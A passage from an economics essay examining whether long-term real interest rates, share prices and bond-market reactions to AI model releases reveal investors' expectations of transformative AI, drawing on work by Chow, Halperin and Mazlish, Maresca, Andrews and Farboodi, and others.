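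This reasoning holds only if money is useless in every outcome. If there is a 30 percent chance that it keeps its value, the claim is worth up to $30, before any allowance for risk or delay. The reply calls the assumption unrealistic and accepts it only for the sake of argument. A trader could also profit earlier, by selling to investors who change their minds while money still matters. The reply objects that this is a bet on other people's opinions, not on AI. That is also true of most trades that would take decades to settle, and some of those are still profitable.

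Beliefs can also affect prices through people's decisions to save or borrow, even if no one trades on them for profit. Chow and colleagues imagine someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance of human extinction next year and otherwise expects an unchanged income. At an interest rate of zero, this person can borrow $10 and expect to repay only $5. Borrowing stays attractive until the interest rate reaches 100 percent, when the expected repayment is $10. The borrower gains by spending now, even if other investors never recognize the danger. If enough people saved less or borrowed more for this reason, interest rates would rise before any catastrophe occurred.

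The reply's main objection is that something like tens of millions of people would have to save less. It puts the world's assets at $500 trillion or more and annual saving at between a quarter and a third of world output, and even billionaires can't spend enough on themselves to affect such totals. On this view, interest rates reflect the beliefs of prosperous households more than those of the best-informed investors. The number of people is only a guess, but the difference from the secret coups is important, because in those cases a few buyers could move a company's shares. Low interest rates are therefore better evidence that a belief has not spread widely than that experts reject it.

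Relative prices can also respond to a catastrophe that some assets would survive. Chow and colleagues cite research finding that, during the Cuban missile crisis, shares did worse for companies headquartered in cities that Soviet missiles were more likely to hit. They consider the research on such disasters severely limited, but this finding suggests that some investors took the danger into account.

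### Applying the conditions to transformative AI

AI meets several of the conditions that help markets foresee a shift. Investors follow it closely, unlike South African gold output in the 1890s or a new virus in January 2020. Thousands of analysts study the companies that make chips, run data centers and train models, and their forecasts cover the next few years, when any rapid change might begin. A trader who expects faster progress does not have to wait for other investors to notice AI.

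Investors can also bet on transformative AI through liquid assets. In a comment on the 2023 reply, one reader wrote that he knew many investors who expected transformative AI soon and were betting on it through AI shares, which offered better returns than a bet on interest rates. People who foresaw rising AI sales had already made a lot of money from the chipmaker Nvidia. The investors he knew thought property rights might survive, so the risk of being unable to collect their winnings did not deter them. He thought they were still too few to set prices in the semiconductor industry, and that most money in AI shares belonged to people who did not expect explosive progress.

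Evidence about AI also arrives publicly and gradually. Laboratories release new models every few months, outsiders test them, and companies report their AI revenue each quarter. Traders who expect rapid progress can therefore make or lose money long before AI transforms the economy, and those who are repeatedly right attract more money to invest. Bondholders likewise received repeated news as war approached in Scandinavia. A surprising result could also prompt traders who had been waiting for one another to act at the same time.

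The lack of precedent makes transformative AI harder for markets to foresee. No investor has lived through a change in growth as large as the one it implies, and the Industrial Revolution was too slow to be a useful comparison. An investor who accepts that AI is improving quickly still has to judge whether this will raise growth by half a percentage point or by ten points. Economists disagree about that too, so investors have no agreed figure to adopt. In the mortgage crisis, investors at least had models for estimating the losses from a fall in house prices.

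Transformative AI also has no fixed arrival date. If it is fifteen years away, that is far beyond the five-year horizon that DellaVigna and Pollet found, and a fund manager who bets on it may lose clients many times before being right. Public evidence makes the bet pay off sooner only if it changes other investors' minds. They could instead conclude from each new model that AI is a profitable but ordinary technology, in which case the price of a thirty-year bond might not move.

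The payoffs are uncertain even if money keeps its value. Governments might tax AI profits heavily or take control of the companies. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a different kind of redistribution, in which automation transfers wages to the people who control AI systems, and each household's share depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Money would then become more important as that date approached, the opposite of what the 2023 reply assumed. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a newer paper by Maresca in which safe interest rates fall to near zero while economic growth rises from 2 to 11 percent. In that scenario, someone who correctly foresaw transformative AI and bet on higher interest rates would lose money.

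These conditions favor AI shares over long-term bonds. AI shares respond to profits expected within a few years, and a modest number of convinced buyers can move them. Long-term bond prices depend on much more distant events and on how much money is saved by millions of people who may never have considered transformative AI. If investors are underestimating AI, share prices will probably correct first. The longest well-supported lead time in the table is one to three years, for London before the Second World War. If AI follows the same pattern, calm bond prices are some evidence against a transformation within the next two or three years, but much weaker evidence against one in the 2040s.

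## Reading long-term real interest rates

Bonds may be slow to reflect a distant upheaval, but they have an advantage over shares as a gauge of AI. The prospect of either fast growth or extinction should lower the price of a long-term bond and so raise its yield, whereas fast growth could raise share prices and extinction would make shares worthless. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this reasoning in their January 2023 essay *AGI and the EMH* to estimate how soon investors expected transformative AI.

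People who expect either riches or extinction save less and borrow more, which pushes interest rates up. But Britain sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4 percent in autumn 2021, and the thirty-year US real yield was only 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors gave a low probability to either outcome within thirty to fifty years and were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years.

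The claim has become more modest since then. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish turned the essay into an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), that November. They defined the good case as world economic growth above 30 percent a year and the bad case as human extinction, and added evidence from many countries. In a Mercatus Center podcast recorded on March 31, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said the thirty-year real yield, then 2.75 percent, was the highest in 20 or 25 years but far below what investors would demand if they shared the expectations common in San Francisco. He said that yields mainly rule out the most extreme scenario in the near term, and that growth of 5 percent would be hard to detect from them. The arithmetic below supports this narrower claim better than the essay's original one.

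### The rate equation

A safe bond costs the average discount factor over all the futures in which it might pay, so a formula for the discount factor leads to a formula for the interest rate. For a bond that pays one unit of consumption in a year, the standard model uses

M = e^(−ρ) × e^(−λ) × (C₁/C₀)^(−γ)

Here ρ is impatience, the rate at which people discount the future just because it is later. λ is the yearly risk of extinction, so e^(−λ) is the chance that humanity survives the year. C₁/C₀ is next year's consumption divided by this year's. γ is risk aversion, which determines how fast an extra dollar loses value as people become richer. If γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, and if γ is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.

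Suppose the growth rate of consumption follows a bell curve with average g and standard deviation σ. The average of M, which is the bond's price, is then e^(−ρ − λ − γg + ½γ²σ²). The yield is minus the logarithm of the price:

r = ρ + λ + γg − ½γ²σ²

In words, the real interest rate equals impatience, plus extinction risk, plus expected growth multiplied by risk aversion, minus a term for precautionary saving. Chow and colleagues give the same equation in slightly different symbols and include extinction risk in ρ.

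Precaution lowers the rate because people value money most in the futures where they are poor. Suppose γ is 3 and income next year is equally likely to be 10 percent higher or 10 percent lower. A dollar next year will be worth either 25 percent less to people than a dollar today or 37 percent more. The average is 6 percent more, so people would save even if they got back slightly less than they put in. Ordinary income fluctuations are much smaller. If σ is 2 percent and γ is 1, the precaution term is only 0.02 percentage points.

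Uncertainty about average growth over several decades matters more, because an error in the average adds up each year. If investors' estimate of average growth over the next thirty years has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the precaution term in a thirty-year yield is 0.15 points when γ is 1 and 0.6 points when γ is 2.

The 2023 essay's main example leaves out precaution. With ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1, growth of 2 percent a year gives a real rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. Real rates in the essay's data never went above 5 percent. A yearly extinction risk of 1 percent adds 1 percentage point to the rate.

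The equation describes long-term rates better than short-term ones. When a central bank raises rates to fight inflation, growth slows, so over a year or two high real rates often go with weak growth. Over decades, wages and prices have time to adjust, so high expected growth should cause high real rates.

### Do rates follow expected growth?

To test this, Chow and colleagues used about thirty years of surveys, covering 89 countries, in which professional forecasters predict growth and inflation ten years ahead. They compared the growth forecasts with two measures of the ten-year real rate, one from inflation-linked bonds and the other from ordinary bonds after subtracting forecast inflation. They subtracted an estimate of default risk from both.

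Countries and years with higher expected growth had higher real rates. When expected growth was one percentage point higher, real rates were about 0.6 points higher on inflation-linked bonds, but only 0.2 points higher on ordinary ones. Chow and colleagues trusted changes over time more than levels, because errors in measuring a country's default risk distort levels more. Their twelve estimates based on changes ranged from 0.23 to 0.99 points and averaged 0.53.

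At the average estimate, a rise in expected growth from 2 to 30 percent would raise real rates by about 15 percentage points, roughly half the rise in the essay's example but still too large to miss. This extrapolates far beyond the data, however. Chow and colleagues dropped every case in which forecast growth moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys, so their estimate rests on small revisions to ordinary forecasts. Changes in expected growth also explained at most 10 percent of the variation in changes in real rates.

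These correlations also don't prove cause and effect, since good news about a country can affect both forecasts and bonds for other reasons. The 2023 paper described a planned causal test, still in progress, based on announcements of new patents. According to the abstract of the December 2024 version, which an investment blog reposted as *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), higher growth expectations do cause higher long-term real rates.

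Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing studied seven centuries of interest rates and found no lasting rise at the Industrial Revolution. Chow and colleagues distrust such long records because their yields also reflect expected inflation and default risk. For example, rates in one record rise sharply during the Napoleonic wars, when lenders had good reason to doubt that governments would repay.

### From a probability to a yield

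The jump from 3 to 31 percent applies if everyone is certain that explosive growth is starting now. If investors instead see a 20 percent chance that transformative AI arrives before a thirty-year bond matures, the bond's yield should rise by at most 0.74 percentage points, well below the 5.6 points they would get by taking a fifth of the 28-point jump.

Investors price a bond by averaging the value of its payoff across possible futures, so it is a mistake to average the yields instead. Suppose a bond that pays a single inflation-protected dollar in thirty years would cost 54.9 cents, a yield of 2 percent, if nobody had heard of AI. Investors then come to believe there is a 20 percent chance of transformative AI before the bond matures, and that a dollar would then be worth nothing to them because they would be either dead or immensely rich. The bond is as useful as before in the other 80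 percent of futures, so its price falls by only a fifth, to 43.9 cents, and its yield rises to 2.74 percent.

If p is the chance of arrival before maturity, the general formula is

added yield = −ln(1 − p) / years to maturity

The table applies it to bonds of two maturities. The middle column assumes that a dollar keeps a quarter of its value after transformative AI, rather than becoming worthless.

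| Chance of arrival before the bond matures | Points added to a 30-year yield, dollar worthless | Points added to a 30-year yield, dollar keeps a quarter of its value | Points added to a 10-year yield, dollar worthless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.26 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.54 | 2.23 |
| 50% | 2.31 | 1.57 | 6.93 |
| 90% | 7.68 | 3.75 | 23.03 |

A 10 percent chance of extinction plus a 10 percent chance of total abundance has the same effect on long-term real interest rates as a 20 percent chance of either.

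The figures are maximums only if transformative AI changes nothing before it arrives and people consume as much today as they otherwise would. If growth speeds up gradually beforehand, even the futures without transformative AI may be richer, which would raise yields further. If large-scale investment left people less to consume now, a dollar today would become more valuable compared with a dollar later, and lenders would demand more interest. Halperin pointed out in the Mercatus Center interview that companies are borrowing heavily to build data centers, and he thinks this demand for capital is probably raising interest rates already. The example also assumes a bond that makes only one payment, whereas most government bonds pay interest twice a year.

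Chow and colleagues avoided the averaging mistake. They explain in their essay that investors weight each future by the value of money in it, and they used a model that does this to predict interest rates from the AI forecasts of the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The model predicted substantially higher rates than those of 2022. Cotra's median date for transformative AI was then 2040, so by her forecast it would more likely than not arrive before a thirty-year bond matured. The table suggests an effect of more than 2 points for someone with those beliefs, but one several times smaller for someone who gives transformative AI a 10 or 20 percent chance.

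Effects of that size are easy to miss because nobody knows what yields would be without AI. The thirty-year real yield was below zero in March 2022 and reached 1.6 percent by December, as the Federal Reserve fought inflation. If AI had caused the whole rise, investors would have gone from ignoring transformative AI to giving it a 38 percent chance within nine months. Between the end of 2022 and Halperin's interview, the yield rose by another 1.15 points. A new 29 percent chance of transformative AI would add the same amount, but AI may have had nothing to do with the rise.

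Economists also struggle to explain slower movements. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, report that many estimates of the natural rate, the real short-term rate expected once temporary disturbances have passed, have risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020. They could not trace most of the increase to news about government budgets, AI or monetary policy, and they call it a puzzle. That increase is larger than the full effect of a 20 percent chance of transformative AI on a thirty-year bond.

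Shorter bonds give clearer evidence, but only about a shorter period. If transformative AI made money worthless, an even chance of its arrival within ten years would add almost 7 percentage points to a ten-year yield, which is more than any plausible error in the baseline. The low yields of 2022 therefore show that bond investors as a group were not confident of transformative AI within a decade. They show much less about how investors judged its chances in the 2040s.

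An analyst can learn more from the same bonds by comparing maturities. If investors put the whole 20 percent chance between years 20 and 30, the twenty-year yield does not change and the thirty-year yield rises by 0.74 percentage points, which means the implied interest rate for the last ten years rises by 2.2 points. But few investors trade on what they expect interest rates to be in twenty years, so this measure is also sensitive to pension funds' needs and other influences on the longest bonds.

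### New goods and richer neighbors

The growth half of the argument depends on a dollar becoming less valuable as people get richer. Nicholas Decker questions this in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025). Economic growth brings new and better goods as well as more of the old ones. Decker's example is television, which has become both cheaper and much better. If AI improves what money can buy so much that a dollar brings more satisfaction in the future than it does now, people should save more, and interest rates would fall as transformative AI approached.

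This is possible in theory. Chow and colleagues cite work by the economist Philip Trammell showing that new goods can keep an extra dollar as valuable as ever, even while consumption grows without limit. But if γ is 1 and people become ten times as rich, an extra dollar would normally be worth a tenth as much to them. New goods would have to make it ten times as valuable as that to leave interest rates unchanged, and even more valuable to lower them. Better televisions would not do this, but an expensive treatment that added decades of healthy life might, because someone who could not quite afford it would value every extra dollar highly.

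People may also care more about how their consumption compares with other people's than about how much they consume. If they cared only about the comparison, growth that enriched everyone equally would give nobody a reason to save less. Chow and colleagues accept this but think people care at least partly about their own level of consumption, in which case growth still raises rates, though by less. Neither objection applies to extinction, because no goods would be available.

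### Who would own the gains?

The reasoning so far depends on everyone sharing equally in the gains from AI. If only the owners of AI companies expect to become rich, most people still have good reason to save. Chow and colleagues reply that wealthy people have the most influence on asset prices, so their wish to spend early would outweigh other people's wish to save. They also argue that an economy could not grow by 30 percent a year without spreading the benefits widely. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built two models in which the division of the gains determines what happens to interest rates, and they give opposite results.

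In the 2025 model, transformative AI raises productivity growth from 1.8 to 30 percent a year and replaces all human workers. In the main version, a household that is 10 percent richer at that moment gets 10 percent more AI labor, and so more of the wages that workers used to earn. Maresca took the chance of arrival in each year from Cotra's forecasts and from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. These are the interest rates in the model's first year, years before most of the arrivals:

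| Source of arrival dates | Race for wealth? | One-year rate | Thirty-year rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra | No | 3.1% | 7.2% |
| Cotra | Yes | 9.9% | 12.2% |
| Metaculus | No | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Metaculus | Yes | 16.3% | 12.5% |

If no one expected transformative AI, the rate would be about 2.8 percent. The rows without a race show the effect of expected growth alone, which is large for thirty-year bonds and tiny for one-year bonds. The race raises the rates on both.

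Interest rates rise in this model even though households save about 80 percent of output, which would normally push rates down. Only capital, such as machines and data centers, counts in the race, so a household that lends money instead of buying capital demands a high rate in compensation. Saving this much gains no household a larger share, because every other household saves just as much. It also leaves people consuming very little today, which breaks one of the assumptions behind the thirty-year maximums above.

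The result depends heavily on the assumption that bonds don't count as wealth. If households could win AI labor by holding government bonds as well as machines, they would have no reason to demand extra interest on the bonds. The extra saving would then push bond yields down along with the return on capital, which falls in the model as capital accumulates. Maresca calls the predicted saving rates "admittedly extreme" and notes that most households probably do not share the forecasters' beliefs.

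The 2026 model, in which safe interest rates fall to near zero despite much faster growth, allows households to differ. According to the abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution, yields fall slightly at all maturities, and the equity premium, the extra return on shares over safe bonds, rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent. Workers who may lose their wages to AI want safe bonds because those savings will still be there if that happens. In the 2025 model this fear has no effect on the outcome, because identical households receive identical shares of the AI labor.

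Such fear could have a large effect on the yield of a thirty-year bond. Suppose savers again see a 20 percent chance of transformative AI, but expect it to halve their consumption. If γ is 2, a dollar would be worth four times as much to them afterwards. The average value of the bond's payoff rises from 1 to 0.8 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6, and its yield falls by ln(1.6)/30, or 1.57 percentage points. If savers instead expected AI to make them richer, the same probability could raise the yield by at most 0.74 points. The upward effect is limited because a dollar's value to savers can't fall below zero, but that value can rise without limit as they become poorer.

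People who expect to own the AI could partly offset this by borrowing against their future wealth, which would supply the safe bonds that workers want. If lenders accepted expected AI profits as security, the two groups would share the risk, and the yield would fall by less or might even rise. In practice, few owners can pledge profits from a technology that does not exist yet.

*Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, by the bond fund manager PIMCO, makes a similar case to bond investors. PIMCO thinks AI may act more like an increase in risk than an increase in growth, because share prices suggest that a small group will receive most of the gains. It contrasts this with the internet boom of the late 1990s, when new technology mostly made workers more productive and incomes rose widely.

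Lost wages could also affect interest rates by reducing what people spend. In its 2026 annual report, the BIS, a bank that serves central banks, considered a scenario in which automation displaces so many workers that companies run short of customers and stop investing in further automation. Growth eventually falls below its earlier pace. The natural rate first rises, then drops below its pre-AI level. A thirty-year yield averages over both periods, so it might hardly move. For example, ten years with rates 2 percentage points higher and twenty years with rates 1 point lower would cancel out.

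Federal Reserve officials have disagreed on the same question. According to Christensen and Rudebusch, the Fed governor Michael Barr slightly raised his estimate of the natural rate because of higher productivity. He expects AI to increase investment and to lead households to save less because they anticipate higher wages. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, and Stephen Miran, a former governor, argue that AI will expand what the economy can produce and hold down inflation, which would allow lower rates. The two sides differ partly over timing. Rates have to rise if people spend their expected wealth before the extra goods exist, because demand then exceeds supply, but rates can fall for a while if the goods come first.

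### Safer government debt

A Treasury yield also includes compensation for the risk that the government will not repay in full, and AI could reduce that risk. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron develop this idea in *U.S. Treasury Investors Are Long in AI* (2026). Repayment depends on future taxes, and taxes depend on growth, so anyone who owns a heavily indebted government's bonds is in effect betting that growth will be strong enough to repay them. PIMCO cites their work and lists better expectations for government budgets among the reasons AI might lower yields.

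The effect could be about as large as the one Chow and colleagues are looking for. If investors see a 1 percent chance each year that the government will impose losses of 30 percent on its creditors, they need about 0.3 percentage points of extra yield to compensate. If the prospect of AI-driven growth removed this fear, the yield would fall by about 0.3 points, almost cancelling the 0.35 points that a 10 percent chance of transformative AI would add.

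Inflation-protected bonds are less exposed because the government can't reduce their value through inflation, but it could still default or change the terms. In their cross-country data, Chow and colleagues subtracted an estimate of default risk based on the cost of insuring government bonds, assuming that creditors recover 60 percent after a default. Inferring AI expectations from American yields requires a similar correction.

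Faster growth might not improve government budgets as much as investors hope. Governments raise much of their revenue by taxing wages, and total wages would shrink if AI replaced workers. Governments might also have to support the people who lost their jobs. The debt channel also requires that money still matters after transformative AI, so it is most relevant to a moderate boom and irrelevant to extinction.

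### Saving under the threat of catastrophe

In the equation, extinction risk raises the interest rate one for one only because people who fear extinction save less. Most of the evidence that Chow and colleagues collected on whether people really behave this way concerns their own deaths rather than extinction. In Malawi, families saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. In a separate experiment there, people who had been too pessimistic about their survival invested more in farming and livestock after researchers told them how long they were likely to live. Among Americans at risk of Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, those who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

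These studies show that people plan around how long they expect to live. Human extinction would also kill a saver's children, which removes the reason to save for an inheritance and should make the effect on saving stronger. But the effect could also be weaker, because a genetic test gives a patient reliable personal information, whereas the chance of extinction is disputed among strangers and many people may never take it into account.

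Nuclear war is the closest comparison. The economist Joel Slemrod compared America's private saving rate during the Cold War with opinion polls on the likelihood of nuclear war and with the Doomsday Clock, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' estimate of how close the world is to disaster. Americans tended to save less when fear was greater. He found a similar but weaker pattern across 19 rich countries in the 1980s, and he and Bruce Russett also found that greater fear went with lower saving among 431 Americans surveyed in 1990. Chow and colleagues' 2023 summary reverses the survey result, as is clear from the title of Russett and Slemrod's 1993 paper, *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*.

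The evidence is suggestive at best. Saving rates during the Cold War also changed with inflation, taxes and pensions, and 19 countries are too few to separate the effect of fear from other differences between them. In the survey, gloomy people may have both saved little and expected war, without the expectation causing the low saving. Nuclear war also differs from extinction in that people might expect to survive it, and they might then save more, or buy land and tinned food instead of bonds.

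Even people who believe extinction is a real danger may reasonably plan for the futures in which they survive. A 40-year-old who sees a 10 percent chance of extinction before retirement will still need savings in the other 90 percent of cases. According to the equation, this risk should affect their saving only slightly, since it amounts to 0.35 percent a year and a similarly small rise in interest rates would persuade them to keep saving as before. If most households ignore even that small risk, bond yields contain almost no information about extinction, and low yields count only against a belief in rapid, widely shared growth.

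## Testing whether AI moves bond yields

Long-term real yields are no longer as low as they were when Chow and colleagues wrote their essay. FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026), an official data series, gives these monthly averages:

| Month | Thirty-year real yield | Context |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | −0.44% | Lowest month since the series began in 2010 |
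| November 2022 | 1.60% | OpenAI released ChatGPT on the 30th |
| May 2023 | 1.60% | Four months after the essay |
| October 2023 | 2.48% | Peak for that year |
| September 2024 | 1.93% | Low point for that year |
| May 2025 | 2.62% | |
| May 2026 | 2.73% | |

On August 20, 2026, the Treasury sold thirty-year inflation-protected bonds at a real yield of 2.973 percent, the highest for such an auction since October 2001 (Enna 2026, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*). Daily Federal Reserve figures for the second half of 2026 include readings between 2.96 and 3.03 percent.

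Long-term real rates have risen since May 2023, so anyone who bet on a rise then has made money. A thirty-year inflation-protected bond that the Treasury first sold in February 2026, at a real yield of 2.473 percent, had lost about a tenth of its value by August. If AI caused the whole rise in rates since May 2023, the bond market was late to price it in. Investors would then have raised by at least 34 percentage points the probability they assign to transformative AI arriving within thirty years.

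The timing counts against that explanation, because about three-fifths of the rise from the 2021 low came before ChatGPT's release, when few investors were thinking about AI. Expected inflation doesn't explain the later part of the rise either. The gap between ordinary and inflation-protected thirty-year yields, a rough measure of expected inflation, stayed between about 2.2 and 2.3 percent for the two years before the August auction. DoubleLine's *The Parallel Rise in Real and Nominal Yields* (2026) likewise notes that as the ordinary thirty-year yield rose to 5.27 percent, the highest since 2007, it closely followed the inflation-protected yield.

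To find out whether AI contributed, economists have looked at what yields do when news about AI arrives.

### Thirty model releases

In the July 2026 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi examine 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields tended to fall around these dates. The average fall exceeded 10 basis points at some maturities, and yields were still lower six weeks later.

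Their main window runs from 30 trading days before a release to 30 days after it, and they report results for 15 days on each side as well. They start the window before the release because news leaks. For example, METR, an organization that tests AI models, had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. Most of the fall in yields began 10 to 15 trading days before the release.

Windows this long overlap. Sixteen of the 30 releases came in 2025, so an average trading day that year lay inside about four of the longer windows. Andrews and Farboodi therefore estimate all the effects together:

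change in yield on a day = sum of α(j) over nearby releases + other news

Here j is the number of trading days since a release, negative before it, and α(j) is the typical effect at that distance. For a day that falls three days after one release and ten days before another, the combined effect is α(3) + α(−10). Adding up the α's from the start of the window gives the total effect of a typical release. The method assumes that every release has the same effect and that the effects of neighboring releases add.

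Yields move for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi tested how often random dates would produce such a large movement. They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates in each calendar year as the real releases, and repeated the calculation for each set. This permutation test also accounts for any general trend in yields during a year, because the random dates share it.

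The test assumes that labs don't time their releases in response to one another. A second test, which doesn't need that assumption, keeps the real release dates and shifts the whole history of yields backward or forward by up to 199 trading days. This requires yield data from long after each release, so Andrews and Farboodi had to leave out releases after July 7, 2025.

They also separated good news about the pace of AI from bad news, using forecasts on the site Metaculus of when a single AI system will pass a demanding conversation test, have general robotic abilities and do well on tests of knowledge. The median forecast moved earlier around the dates of 17 releases and later around the dates of 13. The table gives the chance of a movement at least as extreme as the actual one if releases had no effect on yields, corrected for the number of bonds tested.

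| Releases | Random dates, 15-day window | Random dates, 30-day window | Shifted yields, 15-day window | Shifted yields, 30-day window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 that brought forecasts closer | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 that pushed forecasts back | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence is strongest for the releases that brought forecasts forward. Doubling the smaller p-value for each test accounts for having two windows and no reason to prefer either. Under the permutation test, this gives 0.014 for those releases and 0.078 for all 30. In the shorter window, yields tended to fall more after releases that brought the forecast forward by more, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for ten-year inflation-protected bonds. In the longer window the correlation was 0.22, which could easily be chance.

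Andrews and Farboodi tested how robust the result was. One worry was that the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank could have moved yields, since it happened on March 10, 2023, four days before OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released its first Claude model. Dropping any single date changed the result little, but dropping certain sets of two or three made it statistically insignificant, even though yields still fell. The result for long maturities also held after controlling for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news, and in comparisons with random sets of Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports and technology conferences.

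The S&P 500 and the shares of Nvidia, whose chips several of the labs use, mostly moved no differently around releases than around random dates. This casts some doubt on the claim that investors were learning about AI, because releases that changed their view of the whole economy would probably also have moved the share price of one of the companies most dependent on AI. Investors may have learned something that mattered for bonds but had offsetting effects on shares, or the bond movements may partly reflect other news.

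### What investors would have to believe

Chow and colleagues argue that news of faster AI progress should raise yields, but yields fell. In the standard rate equation, a lower yield means lower expected growth, a smaller chance of extinction or total abundance, or more uncertainty about growth.

Andrews and Farboodi used the interest rates implied for years 11 to 20, when AI would have had time to affect growth. Rates fell by about the same amount across those years. Greater uncertainty about average growth should have lowered rates more for more distant years, so it seems to have contributed little. The remaining fall was 0.098 percentage points per release.

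If risk aversion is 2, expected growth would have to fall by half that amount, or 0.049 points a year, with each release. Alternatively, the yearly chance of extinction or total abundance would have to fall by 0.098 points with each release. Over 30 releases, expected growth would have to fall by a total of 1.47 points, or the yearly chance by 2.93 points.

Both totals are hard to believe. The first would mean that investors who expected 2 percent growth in 2022 expected about 0.5 percent by the end of 2025. The second requires the yearly chance to have started at 2.93 percent or higher, since a probability can't fall below zero. That equals a 59 percent chance over thirty years, which alone would have required thirty-year bonds to yield more than the 1.60 percent they paid in November 2022. Andrews and Farboodi call the implied changes large and the model's assumptions implausible. The totals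 also assume that nothing between releases reversed the changes.

Around the releases, long-term ordinary bonds became more expensive relative to inflation-protected bonds with the same maturity date. The change was only marginally significant at nine years but clearer at longer maturities. A smaller chance of extinction or abundance would not change this relative price, so it can't be the whole explanation. The change suggests that investors also lowered their forecasts of inflation.

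The fall in yields would make more sense if bond buyers expected to lose from AI, as in Maresca's 2026 model, or if AI made government debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi add an explanation based on work by the economist Ricardo Caballero. Wealthy households save a larger share of their income, so if AI makes them richer, they will save more and may buy more bonds. Yields could then fall even if investors expect faster growth.

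The other price data don't clearly support any of these accounts. The cost of insuring US government debt against default mostly did not change around the releases, which counts against the idea that the debt became safer. Share prices did not rise, which makes explanations in which shareholders gain from AI less convincing. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were not publicly traded during these years, so some of the gains could have gone to their owners without appearing in a stock index.

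None of these accounts explains why yields fell after good news but did not rise after bad. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news wasn't really bad. The forecast probability on another Metaculus question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 releases that pushed back the forecast arrival date and 1.3 points around the other 17. But that probability had been above 95 percent since fall 2023 and had little room to rise, so it provides almost no evidence about most of the releases.

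### Open and closed models

All the flagship models in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample are closed, meaning the company keeps the model on its own computers and sells access. Other labs publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model works, so anyone can download, modify and run them. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) added these open models and found that yields moved in the opposite direction around their releases.

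His sample has 24 closed and 23 open releases, the latter from companies such as Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. These are the changes in thirty-year yields from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after, with the range across his estimates:

| | Ordinary bonds | Inflation-protected bonds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed releases | Fell 13 to 18 basis points | Fell 7 to 10 |
| Open releases | Rose 11 to 15 basis points | Rose 7 to 9 |

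When he pooled all the releases, the effect was close to zero. An earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's estimates implied that the releases of 2023 and 2024 left long-term yields 1.5 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been. If open models raise yields by nearly as much as closed models lower them, the total effect of AI news could be small.

The difference between the two groups is more reliable than the rise after open releases, which is often hard to distinguish from the general upward trend in yields. Open models tend to be less capable, and many come from China. But Björkegren found no meaningful difference in yields when he divided the releases by quality or by distance from the best model of the time, or the open ones by country of origin.

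He offers several possible explanations. Open models let many more companies build their own AI systems, and those companies may need to borrow. Investors may also expect open models to spread the gains more widely, which should raise yields by making more savers feel rich. The pattern may instead come from other events that coincided with the releases, which is a serious possibility with only about two dozen releases in each group over less than three years.

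Björkegren also found no clear difference between releases that brought AI forecasts closer and those that pushed them back, whereas that difference was Andrews and Farboodi's most convincing result. The two findings may be compatible, because if faster progress lowers yields when the model is closed and raises them when it is open, the effects cancel in a sample containing both. His separate estimates for closed and open models fit this pattern but are extremely imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi added Meta and DeepSeek releases to their sample, bringing it to 44 dates, they still found that yields fell around releases that brought forecasts closer, though the statistical evidence was weaker.

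If bond investors respond to who controls AI, yield changes on the days models are released are a poor measure of when investors expect transformative AI. On this evidence, an open and a closed model that show the same technical progress can move yields in opposite directions.

### Shorter windows and the natural rate

A window of six or twelve weeks contains a lot of other news. Christensen and Rudebusch used only three days, from the day before each release to the day after. They also studied the natural rate instead of yields. A thirty-year yield includes a term premium, the extra return investors want for tying up their money, and this premium can change for reasons unrelated to growth. Christensen and Rudebusch used four statistical models that remove the premium and estimate, for each day, the real short-term rate investors expect five to ten years ahead.

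They then added up the changes in each estimate around three types of news. The table covers the period from each estimate's low point in 2020 or 2021 to September 30, 2025. All figures are in basis points.

| Model | Total rise | Around budget news | Around AI releases | Around Federal Reserve meetings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLR | 96 | 17 | −27 | −31 |
| DKW | 147 | 34 | −35 | −39 |
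| CR (TIPS only) | 123 | 18 | −26 | −16 |
| CR (TIPS only, adjusted for liquidity) | 100 | 21 | −23 | −6 |
| Average | 116 | 23 | −28 | −23 |

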